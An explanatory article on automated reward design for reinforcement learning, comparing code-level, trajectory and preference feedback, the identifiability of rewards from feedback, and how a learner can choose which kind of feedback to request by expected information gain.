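# Choosing among code, trajectory and preference feedback to refine a reward function with fewer training runs

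## Why does testing a reward function require training a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. To write a reward function for a task such as getting a robot to open a drawer, an engineer has to express the goal as a formula over positions, speeds and contacts, and the first attempt is often wrong. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent rated their own rewards sub-optimal.

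The designer proposes a reward function, trains an agent on it, looks at what the agent does, and revises the function. This loop is usually called iterative reward design, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated versions of it. Language models now do much of the proposing and revising, and they write reward code quickly, but each complete training, or training run, still takes hours or days. The number of training runs therefore largely determines how long it takes to find a good reward function.

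### Opening a drawer

Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, includes one in which the arm has to open a drawer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, describe it to their language model in six words: "Open a drawer by its handle." At every time step the agent receives the state, which includes the position of the robot's hand, the opening of its gripper and the position of the drawer. It responds with an action, four numbers between −1 and 1 that move the hand and work the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network. An attempt at the task, or episode, lasts up to 500 steps, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

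G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 (0.99 in these Meta-World experiments) and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network over about a million steps to increase the average return.

A policy can earn a high return without opening the drawer. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for every step the hand spends on the handle and a bonus of 50 when the drawer opens, and the episode ends at that moment, as it does in many simulators. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that reaches the handle at step 40 and opens the drawer at step 100 earns a return of about 49. A policy that reaches the handle at step 40 and holds it until time runs out earns about 66. An agent that maximises this reward well will learn to hold the handle and leave the drawer shut.

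So the designer needs a second measure, one that grades the finished policy by what it achieves. On Meta-World this benchmark score is the share of test episodes in which the simulator registers success at least once, and the policy that clings to the handle scores zero. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew the distinction in 2009, and it gives the reward design problem its standard form:

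choose R to maximise E[ F(A(R)) ]

R is a candidate reward function, A is the learning procedure that takes R and produces a policy, and F is the score of that policy. E stands for an average, because chance in training means the same reward can yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.

Using F directly as the agent's reward can fail because the agent may almost never earn it. For one cabinet-opening task in the Eureka experiments, F is 1 if the cabinet's position reading exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. An arm that starts by moving at random will almost never open the cabinet that far, so nearly every early episode returns zero and the algorithm has nothing to improve on. Designers therefore add terms for intermediate steps, such as approaching or gripping the handle, but each added term could reward the wrong behavior.

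### What the code leaves out

A careful reader could catch the drawer mistake on paper, but most failures are harder to see because F(A(R)) depends on A as well as on R. The learning procedure starts from a random network and learns from whatever that network happens to try. Reading the reward function doesn't show whether the procedure will ever find the pulling motion, because that depends on how large the pull term is relative to the others, how soon the hand first bumps the drawer, and the algorithm and its settings.

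*Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the Meta-World benchmark, describes the first version's hand-written reward, which led the arm through a sensible sequence: move above the object, open the gripper, descend, close the gripper. The designers wrote it for one pick-and-place task and adapted it to the others by removing steps. It worked reasonably well on some of them, but on others, optimising it never produced a policy with a high success rate.

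Language models produce the same spread from a single prompt. In one round on Meta-World's button-pressing task, a model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. The researchers trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of test episodes, and the worst never pressed it. Some of that gap may be luck, since each reward had only one run, but a designer who picked one of the eight by reading them would have risked choosing a reward whose policy never succeeded.

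Comparing a reward function with an expert's apparently helps little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, the hand-written one that ships with the environment. The distance measure ignores differences that leave the optimal policy unchanged. The rank correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 across ten Meta-World tasks and +0.08 across four locomotion and reaching tasks. Correlations on individual tasks reached 0.4 in either direction, so the distance is of little use to a designer who doesn't know in advance which kind of task they have.

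Even when reward code has an obvious omission, it is hard to judge the effect on learning just by reading the code. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared generated reward code for opening a door with expert code. In one case the generated code left out the final stage, holding the door steady, and the policy learned faster than it did under the expert's reward. In another the code left out the change in the door's position, and the policy learned less well.

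A strong enough learning algorithm solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, so the choice of reward hardly matters on those tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View* deliberately used a modest algorithm so that differences between rewards would show. Training is most informative about a reward when the task is hard for the learner, and such tasks also tend to take more compute to train on.

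### One round of Eureka

Eureka turned this loop into a standard recipe for language models. It starts with a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state, with any existing reward removed. A language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, then writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some will crash, but Ma and colleagues chose 16 because a first batch of that size contained at least one program that ran in every environment they tried. Each program has to return the total reward and, separately, the value of every term in it.

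Eureka then trains one policy on each working candidate, which takes a lot of compute. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the benchmark's default settings. It scores each policy with F and keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.

The system then sends the language model a report, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of each term and of the task score at intervals through the winning run, with the maximum, mean and minimum. The prompt adds some rules of thumb. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a term barely changes during training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, so the model should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. If one term is much larger than the rest, the model should rescale it to a suitable range. The model then uses the winner and its report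 to write 16 new candidates for the next round.

The report matters because F is a single number and doesn't show which term failed. When Ma and colleagues cut the report down to the task score alone, the average normalised score on their nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Using several rounds also helps, at least on hard tasks. In a later test of Eureka with a fixed total of 16 candidates, using them all in one round gave the worst results on Meta-World's drawer-opening task, and spreading them over several rounds did better. Seven of the ten tasks in that test showed no clear difference.

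A full Eureka search trains up to 80 policies, one for each of 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds. The Eureka paper's pseudocode includes the first batch in the five rounds, and its appendix specifies one PPO run for each intermediate reward. Sun and colleagues give a figure of 96 because they count queries to the language model and treat the first batch as an extra round. The number of policies can fall below 80 because a program that crashes never reaches training. On the twelve tasks that Sun and colleagues used, about 17 per cent of Eureka's programs failed to execute. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times per environment, training up to 400 policies, and then trained five more on the final reward to measure it properly.

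### A viewer instead of a score

Eureka needs the function F, which many tasks lack. Text2Reward uses a person's feedback instead. The language model writes one reward, the system trains a policy on it, and a user watches videos of the result and describes in ordinary language what is wrong. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by the edge of its door. A success test would pass this because the cabinet is open, but the robot may damage the furniture or itself. The user says "use the door handles", and the model rewrites the reward.

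This method needs only one training run per round, compared with up to 16 for Eureka, and requires no programming skill, but someone has to watch the videos. The results also depend on the first version of the reward function. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly one when the model had seen an expert's reward for a related task before writing that version. The comments helped less without that example.

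Ma and colleagues tried a similar substitution in Eureka to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They used one reward per round and replaced the automatic report with a person's comments. They then showed 20 students videos of the result beside videos of the best policy from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained on human comments, although it ran a little slower and forward speed was the official score for the task. The students evidently cared about more than speed, so even F only approximates the intended reward, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down.

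### The price of a run

One training run of a million steps on a Meta-World task takes about half an hour on a single graphics card, according to both Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, who used different cards. At that rate, 80 runs one after another take 40 hours. Runs take much longer in harder simulations. Sun and colleagues needed 2.1 hours per run for a cabinet drawer task in ManiSkill2, another robotics benchmark, so 80 runs would take a week.

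*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that a production-quality agent for the racing game takes about ten days to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Eighty such runs in sequence would take more than two years. During the reward search, the team shortened each run to about two days and used full-length training only for the final reward.

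Language-model training can take relatively little compute, at least in small experiments. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that each candidate reward took 40 to 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and a search over 50 candidates took about 40 hours. A run's length had no clear relation to the quality of the reward.

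Fast simulation makes it practical to train more policies. Eureka used a simulator that runs on the GPU and finished each search in under a day on a machine with eight A100s. For a team with a similar setup, 80 runs may be acceptable. For the racing team, each avoided run saves about two days, even at the shortened length.

### Three kinds of feedback

Avoiding runs means getting more out of the evidence already in hand, and that evidence comes in three forms.

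Code-level feedback is about the reward program and its terms. For the drawer, it might be an error message about an undefined variable, or a log in which the reach term rises early in training while the pull term stays at 0.00 throughout. The log shows which term needs work, but not what the arm is doing instead of pulling.

Trajectory-level feedback comes from a single episode. It can be a step-by-step record, which might show that the hand reached the handle at step 40 and the gripper was still open at step 400. It can also be a viewer's comment that the robot is dragging the drawer by its edge. A log of reward terms would include that information only if someone had already written a term for edges.

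Preference feedback is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another, for example that an episode in which the hand opened the drawer is better than one in which it only held on. The judgement doesn't include a reason, but it is easy to give and easy to check against any candidate reward function, because the candidate can score both recordings. A report that a candidate agrees with seven out of ten such judgements is also preference feedback.

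The usual way to connect preferences with numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Applied to two trajectories a and b with returns G(a) and G(b), it gives

P(a preferred to b) = exp G(a) / ( exp G(a) + exp G(b) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. It is one half when the returns are equal, 73 per cent for a lead of 1, and 88 per cent for a lead of 2. The model therefore allows for judges who are inconsistent on close calls and reliable on clear ones. Researchers also use the model in reverse, collecting the judgements first and then looking for the scores, or the reward function, that make those judgements most probable.

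Under the faulty drawer reward, holding on returned 66 and opening the drawer returned 49. By the formula, a judge who shared that reward would prefer the open drawer less than once in ten million comparisons, whereas any real judge would prefer it every time. Comparing two recorded episodes is therefore enough to reject the reward without training a policy on it. Passing the same check is much weaker evidence that a reward works, since a reward can rank finished episodes correctly and still give an untrained policy nothing to learn from. The check also requires recordings, which usually come from an earlier training run.

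Eureka revises its rewards from code-level feedback and Text2Reward mainly from comments on trajectories, and both train new policies in every round. Later systems kept this loop but changed parts of it. CARD, by Sun and colleagues, uses all three kinds of feedback and skips training when a revised reward ranks stored trajectories badly. The Gran Turismo system discards the candidate rewards that agree least with earlier preferences before training policies on the rest. Other systems replace the benchmark score with a vision-language model's evaluation of the policy's behavior, or start each policy from the best earlier one. By 2026, the software from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* could express 14 published methods as settings of one program.

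## What does each kind of feedback reveal about the intended reward?

To revise a reward from feedback, a system must assume how that feedback relates to the intended reward. The Bradley–Terry model provides such an assumption for preferences between two trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to many other kinds of human behavior, such as showing a robot a task, pushing its arm aside, switching it off or writing a reward function for it.

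### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues assume that a person who gives feedback is picking one option from a set, and is more likely to pick options that do well under the intended reward. The person may never see the set. For example, someone who demonstrates how to open a drawer implicitly chooses that motion over every other way of moving the arm.

Each option also has to be translated into behavior, because returns belong to trajectories, and a push or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The rule that translates them is called the grounding function, ψ. If G is the return under the intended reward, the probability that the person picks option c is

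P(c) = exp( β G(ψ(c)) ) / Σ exp( β G(ψ(c′)) )

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. If an option stands for a range of trajectories, G is their average return. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option. With two trajectories as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Raising β to 5 makes a lead of 1 in return win more than 99 per cent of the time, up from 73 per cent.

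A learner applies the formula in reverse, starting with a range of possible reward functions and giving more weight to those that make the person's choice probable. If the person never makes mistakes, the learner can discard every reward function under which another option would have been better.

| Feedback | Options | Behavior each option stands for | What an error-free choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
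| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself | The chosen trajectory is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself | The demonstration is at least as good as all of them |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position | The new path is at least as good as the path from any other push |
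| Written reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | What the robot does when it optimises that reward in the training environment | The resulting behavior is at least as good as any other reward would have produced |

The third column largely determines how much computation it takes to use the evidence. To check a candidate reward against a comparison, a program adds up the candidate's rewards along two recordings. A demonstration is also a recording, but its formula includes a sum over every trajectory the arm could have made, which learners have to approximate.

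Interpreting a written reward requires finding the behavior it produces, which takes planning or training. The sum in the formula requires the same work for every other reward the designer could have written. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this planning step a bottleneck. In a robot-arm example, Jeon and colleagues represented the possible rewards with 1,371 settings of three weights and ran a motion planner on each. If each setting instead needed half an hour of reinforcement learning, the calculation would take about four weeks.

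### One preference and two weights

Take a simplified reward for the drawer task, with two terms and a weight on each:

G = a × opening + b × closeness

Opening and closeness are totals over an episode, weighted by a and b in the reward. In trajectory A, the arm opens the drawer, with an opening of 1 and a closeness of 2. In trajectory B, it holds the handle until time runs out, with an opening of 0 and a closeness of 5. The returns are therefore a + 2b for A and 5b for B. If a reliable judge prefers A, then a + 2b > 5b, so a > 3b.

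This is enough to reject a candidate with a = 2 and b = 1, which gives A a return of 4 and B a return of 5, but it doesn't single out a replacement. The weights a = 4, b = 1 pass, as do a = 400, b = 1 and a = 40, b = 10. The last pair is the first multiplied by ten. Multiplying both weights by a positive number never changes a ranking, so no error-free comparison can determine the overall scale.

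Even a = 1, b = −1 satisfies a > 3b, though this reward penalises the hand for being near the handle, and an arm that had never opened the drawer would probably learn to stay away from it. On a plane with axes a and b, the points that satisfy the condition all lie on one side of a line through the origin. Since scale doesn't matter, only the direction of (a, b) counts, and one comparison rules out half of the directions.

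A comparison also gives no information about anything the two trajectories have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. One route goes over the rug and the other goes around it, and both end at the goal. A preference for the route around the rug rules out rewards that favor the rug, but doesn't constrain the value of reaching the goal. If both drawer recordings had shown the same opening, the preference would have depended on b alone.

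### What a trace of the terms adds

Suppose the designer trains a policy on the faulty weights, a = 2 and b = 1, and logs both terms. Average closeness rises from 0.5 to 5 over the run while opening stays at 0.00. The policy has learned to get all of its return from closeness.

The trace shows that the policy never opened the drawer during training, so the term multiplied by a was always zero. Raising a from 2 to 4, the obvious repair based on the preference alone, would therefore not change the learner's rewards. The reward needs a term for an earlier step that the arm does reach by accident, such as closing the gripper or moving the drawer slightly.

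A logged trace of a reward term is evidence about the learning procedure. The formula above doesn't turn it into evidence of what the designer wants, because nobody makes a choice when a program logs a reward term. If the task had been to hold the handle, the same trace would describe a success. The trace has to be combined with a task score, a preference or a person's description before anyone can tell from it which way to change the reward.

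Ma and colleagues log the reward's terms partly to record how well this particular learner optimised each one. When they removed this log from Eureka's feedback, scores fell much more on higher-dimensional tasks than on simple ones.

A trace still doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) points out that in Eureka and its successors, the language model receives the training results but has to infer which incentive caused a failure. The paper's system, for teams of cooperating agents, directly measures how the reward affects action preferences and cooperation and includes those measurements in the feedback.

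### What a step-by-step record adds

Totals also don't show when the reward was earned. A closeness total of 5 could come from 0.01 at each of 500 steps, with the hand hovering at a distance throughout, in which case the closeness term is probably too weak at a distance. It could also come from 1 at each of five steps, with the hand touching the handle and then moving away, in which case the reward gives no incentive to grip. The trace is the same in both cases, so only the record of the episode can distinguish them.

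Sun and colleagues build this record in CARD by running the trained policy and keeping the episodes with the highest and lowest returns. They sample the states, the rewards and their individual terms at intervals, since little changes from one step to the next. However, sampling every 50 steps could miss the five-step touch.

A trajectory record covers only what the current policy does. It can't show whether the designer would object to any of that behavior unless someone comments on it.

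Sun and colleagues describe one case in detail, unlocking a door. The first revision used the trace and the episode records. The language model added a rotation term and adjusted the weights, but success did not change. The second revision also used preference feedback. The model added a large reward for finishing the task, reworked the grip term and removed the rotation term, and success rose sharply. This is one sequence on one task, and a second revision might have helped whatever feedback it used. Their ablations are better evidence that the three kinds of feedback complement one another, because removing any one kind could significantly reduce success on three Meta-World tasks.

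### Rewards that feedback cannot tell apart

More comparisons would narrow a and b further, but some differences between rewards never show up in any number of comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each source of feedback leaves open when the supply is unlimited. Error-free rankings of whole trajectories leave the scale open, as in the drawer example, and they reveal nothing about situations the agent can never reach. They also leave open a change called potential shaping:

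R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount. Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and 0 to states that end the episode. If Φ is larger when the hand is nearer the handle, the added terms increase the reward when the hand approaches and decrease it when the hand retreats.

Most of these additions to the reward cancel along a trajectory, and after T steps they sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states. With a discount of 0.99, the factor on the last state is below 1% by step 500, and it falls to zero in the infinite trajectories that the theory assumes. If every episode starts from the same value of Φ, every return then shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

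A reward function can agree with every preference and still train badly. For example, a reward given only when a drawer opens and a shaped version that also rewards approaching the drawer can rank all complete trajectories identically and have the same best policy. When they do, the designer can't tell which one to train on from preferences between complete trajectories, however many are collected.

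Short clips reveal more because they can begin and end in different states, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Even error-free comparisons of clips leave the reward's scale undetermined, and sometimes other features too. What the comparisons reveal also depends on how the judge evaluates a clip. Researchers usually assume that the judge adds up the reward within it. The regret model instead assumes that the judge considers how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the regret model has better identifiability, meaning that the judge's answers determine the reward more closely.

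A judge who makes mistakes can reveal the reward's scale, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts how often the judge prefers A to B into the difference between their rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that such noisy comparisons contain strictly more information than perfect ones, but stress that this requires unlimited data and errors that take exactly the form the model assumes.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that how often a judge picks A over B isn't enough to determine how much the judge values each. A judge who picks A 73 per cent of the time may value it one unit more than B, may value the two equally but lean towards A by default when not looking closely, or may slightly prefer B but have a stronger default towards A. The paper proves that any candidate reward fits the data perfectly under some pattern of attention and defaults, so a larger model or more answers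 of the same kind won't settle which reward is right. If the judge has no defaults, the choices still reliably show which option the judge prefers, but not by how much, because differences in attention from pair to pair can account for a gap of any size.

#### When the ambiguity matters

Often it doesn't matter which of the remaining rewards is the right one. If they all have the same best policy, a designer who can find that policy may use any of them. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of feedback narrow the rewards enough for this, as long as the environment stays the same.

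When actions have uncertain results, even an error-free ranking of outcomes may not show which action is better. Suppose a judge ranks a fully open drawer first, a half-open one second and a shut one last. A hard pull opens the drawer fully half the time and otherwise leaves it shut, while a gentle pull always opens it halfway. The ranking fits outcome values of 10, 4 and 0, which make the hard pull better, with an average of 5 against 4. It also fits values of 10, 6 and 0, which make the gentle pull better, with an average of 6 against 5.

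Demonstrations can't show how the reward is divided among an action's possible results, because the best policy depends on the average reward over those results. If a gripper slips on half of its pulls, a reward of 10 for a pull that holds and 0 for a slip has the same average as the reverse. On a gripper that never slips, the first reward gives 10 for every pull and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can assign that action any expected value. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state, as many robot rewards do.

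### A written reward as evidence

Hand-written rewards can also fail in new environments. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt. She never considered lava, so the reward assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into lava when it later encounters some.

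Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward, which they call a proxy reward, as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces behavior she considers good in the environment she had in mind (the last row of the table above). Any two rewards that produce the same behavior on the training maps therefore have equal support, whichever one she wrote. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on maps without lava, so the robot should take seriously the possibility that Alice wants such a penalty.

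In the drawer example, suppose every reward with a > 3b > 0 makes the arm follow trajectory A in the designer's simulator. If she writes a = 10 and b = 1, she reveals no more about the intended weights than that they fall in this range. One of the approximations in *Inverse Reward Design* uses this fact. The robot computes what it would do under the written reward in the training environment, then learns as though the designer had demonstrated that behavior β times. β is larger when the robot treats her as a more reliable designer.

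Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell, and the written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot sampled reward functions consistent with the written one and chose the path that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. When the reward used a terrain classifier's output, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

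The method has a drawback besides the planning it requires. A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the intended one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set can be wider than the set of rewards the designer could write.

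The assumption about the designer may not hold when a language model writes the code. A reward is reasonable evidence of what someone wants if they kept it after watching the trained policy. When a language model has just generated sixteen programs, nobody has checked what behavior any of them produces, so they don't yet provide that evidence.

More environments make the evidence stronger. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as observations of one intended reward. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback in an example where a robot arm must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. Equal weights on the three terms produced the right paths in two training environments, but so did many other weights, some of which brought the arm too close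 to the person in other environments. One improved path and one comparison then ruled out enough of these weights that all the remaining ones gave the right path in four environments.

### Many comparisons against one demonstration

Comparisons can narrow the reward more than demonstrations, even if both reduce to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this for machine teaching, where a teacher who already knows the reward selects examples for a learner. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the feedback contains no errors. Under those assumptions, the complete set of comparisons leaves a smaller range of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

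The drawer example shows why if we add two more trajectories, C and D, from the same starting position. In C, the arm opens the drawer but spends less time near the handle than in A, so its opening and closeness totals are both 1. In D, the arm doesn't move, and both totals are 0. If the intended weights are a = 10 and b = 1, A returns 12, C 11, B 5 and D 0.

| Feedback | What it establishes | Share of directions for (a, b) still possible |
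|---|---|---|
| One comparison, A over B | a > 3b | 50% |
| One demonstration of A | a > 3b and b > 0 | 5.1% |
| All six comparisons | a > 4b and b > 0 | 3.9% |

The demonstration ranks A above B, C and D. These rankings are three of the six comparisons, so the full set of comparisons contains everything in the demonstration. The full set also includes the ranking of C above B, which gives a > 4b. No demonstration would rank C against B, because neither is the best trajectory. The proof for corrections is similar, except that corrections omit rankings between trajectories with different starting states. In both cases, comparisons reveal strictly more only if at least one of the extra rankings doesn't already follow from the others, which Larian and colleagues state as an assumption.

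A single demonstration can still reveal more about the reward than a single comparison. Among 1,000 trajectories there are 499,500 possible comparisons, and one demonstration ranks its trajectory above the other 999. Larian and colleagues compared the types of feedback on a small grid map with two features, drawing between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random and repeating each draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards however many pieces were drawn. Comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces onwards, and corrections and emergency stops levelled off at a much wider range.

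Those budgets count a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although a person may find it much harder to open a drawer with a robot arm than to say which of two videos is better. A demonstration is also informative only because it implies that the person preferred it to the other trajectories they could have shown, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may be wrong about what those were. If the person couldn't have steered the arm along some better path, a learner that assumes they could will wrongly conclude that they preferred their own.

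In larger experiments, the ranking of feedback types varies by task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a Meta-World task and motorway driving. They generated 10,000 items of each kind, learned reward functions from them and trained policies on those rewards. Descriptions, which assign a reward value to a group of similar states and actions, generally did best, along with preferences between such groups. Demonstrations did best on a swimming task. However, the simulated descriptions contained averages of the true reward, which a person could hardly supply.

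The environment also limits what feedback can reveal. Larian and colleagues prove that if no two trajectories in an environment differ in some relevant feature, even unlimited feedback there can't determine that feature's weight, and another environment is needed. They then compared teaching methods on 50 small maps with lava, holding back ten for testing. When the teacher drew examples at random, the learner learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch it. Comparisons brought the loss on the held-back maps close to zero when the teacher instead selected the maps and trajectory pairs, but that teacher already knew the intended reward and could work out which comparisons would be informative.

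## How can a learner work out which kind of feedback to ask for next?

Unlike the teacher in the experiments by Larian and colleagues, a learner has no access to the intended reward. But it can calculate how much it would learn from each possible answer and average these amounts to get the expected information gain. It can do this for any kind of feedback it can interpret as a choice between options, as in the previous section.

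### Expected information gain

Suppose a cabinet has four drawers and a person wants one of them open. The learner doesn't know which, so it gives each of four possible rewards a probability of 1/4. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For four equally likely rewards this comes to 2 bits, and it falls to 0 when one reward is certain. The expected information gain of a query q is the average fall in entropy:

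I(q) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Jeon and colleagues propose that the learner calculate this for each kind of feedback and ask for the kind with the largest value.

In a demonstration, the person steers the arm to the drawer they want. If they never make mistakes, this singles out one reward and gives 2 bits. For a comparison, the learner could show one video in which the arm opens the top two drawers and another in which it opens the bottom two. Either answer leaves two equally likely rewards, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. A comparison between two videos can give at most 1 bit, and it gives less if the split is uneven. Comparing one drawer with the other three gives 0.81 bits on average, because the likelier answer leaves three rewards possible.

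Mistakes reduce the gain further. If one answer in ten is wrong and the person picks the top two drawers, each of those has a probability of 0.45 and each of the bottom two has 0.05. The entropy is then 1.47 bits, so the comparison gains only 0.53 bits.

The same quantity can be written another way, which Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use to explain why it leads to questions people can answer:

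I(q) = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty about the answer)

In the drawer example, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the two videos are almost identical, the learner can't predict the answer, but the person is also guessing, so the gain is close to zero. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better divides the range in half, but no passenger could tell the difference. An earlier method, volume removal, can't filter out such questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing a trajectory with itself is always among its top-scoring questions.

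With this rule, the learner plans only one question ahead. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, and choosing the best next question each time is not guaranteed to come close to it.

### Counting minutes instead of questions

If a demonstration takes five minutes and a comparison takes 15 seconds, an error-free demonstration gives 0.4 bits per minute. Comparisons give 4 bits per minute if every answer is right and 2.1 if one in ten is wrong. In five minutes, the learner could ask for ten comparisons of the top two drawers against the bottom two, and ten of the first and third against the second and fourth. Majority votes would then identify the right drawer more than 99 per cent of the time if the mistakes are independent. Someone who misunderstands a video will probably misunderstand it again, so the learner should vary the recordings.

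Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The penalty can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. They prove that the learner should stop asking when every remaining question's penalty is larger than its information gain.

To subtract time from information, the learner needs an exchange rate between minutes and bits. At 0.2 bits per minute, the demonstration scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the error-prone comparison scores 0.48, so the learner asks for a demonstration. At 0.5 bits per minute, the demonstration scores −0.5 and the comparison 0.41, so it asks for a comparison. The learner chooses the demonstration at the lower rate even though twenty comparisons would fit into the same five minutes, because the rule scores questions one at a time.

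*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses a similar rule as a baseline and tunes the exchange rate. The robot can ask about a preference or request a demonstration of a skill. The baseline scores a preference question by its most informative possible answer instead of the average over answers. A question that separates one drawer from the other three would therefore score 2 bits instead of 0.81, because one of its two answers would identify the drawer.

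Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues describe their algorithm, *INQUIRE*, as the first to optimise the kind of interaction as well as the individual query. It compares the information gain from different kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, corrections and preferences, given what it has learned so far and the robot's current situation. Designers can also penalise some kinds of feedback so that it favours others. It performed more consistently across tasks than the methods they compared it with.

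Answering preference questions seems to take less physical effort than guiding a robot arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants who answered questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while those who guided the arm rated it at 31.7. The study found no evidence that the questions were mentally harder. Each group had only 12 people, but the difference in physical demand is large.

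### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested active choice between demonstrations and comparisons on eight grid maps of 25 by 25 cells, using four for asking questions and four for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of the cells along a path, and the learner had to find the three weights. Each map had ten pairs of start and goal positions to ask about. The simulated person made no mistakes, so each answer ruled out some possible rewards.

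At each step, the program found the best demonstration and the best comparison to request, then chose the one that would leave fewer possible rewards. It asked ten questions in each trial, and the results are averages over 50 true rewards. The main measure was regret on the test maps, which is the true reward of the best path minus the true reward of the path that the robot would choose under a reward it had not yet ruled out. Jeon and colleagues recorded both the average and the worst case.

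Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when little was known about the reward. Their benefit soon levelled off, and comparisons, which worked more slowly, became the better choice. With both available, the learner reached lower average and worst-case regret than with demonstrations alone, and needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone.

This is probably because demonstrations never show which of two inferior paths is better. Once all the remaining candidate reward functions give the same best path between each start and goal, only comparisons can still distinguish them. The pattern matches what Larian and colleagues found with few queries and with unlimited queries.

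The experiment favoured demonstrations in some ways. It counted a demonstration as the same effort as a comparison, and the person demonstrated perfectly. The program also judged a demonstration by how many possible reward functions it would leave on average, but a comparison by how many would remain after the less helpful answer.

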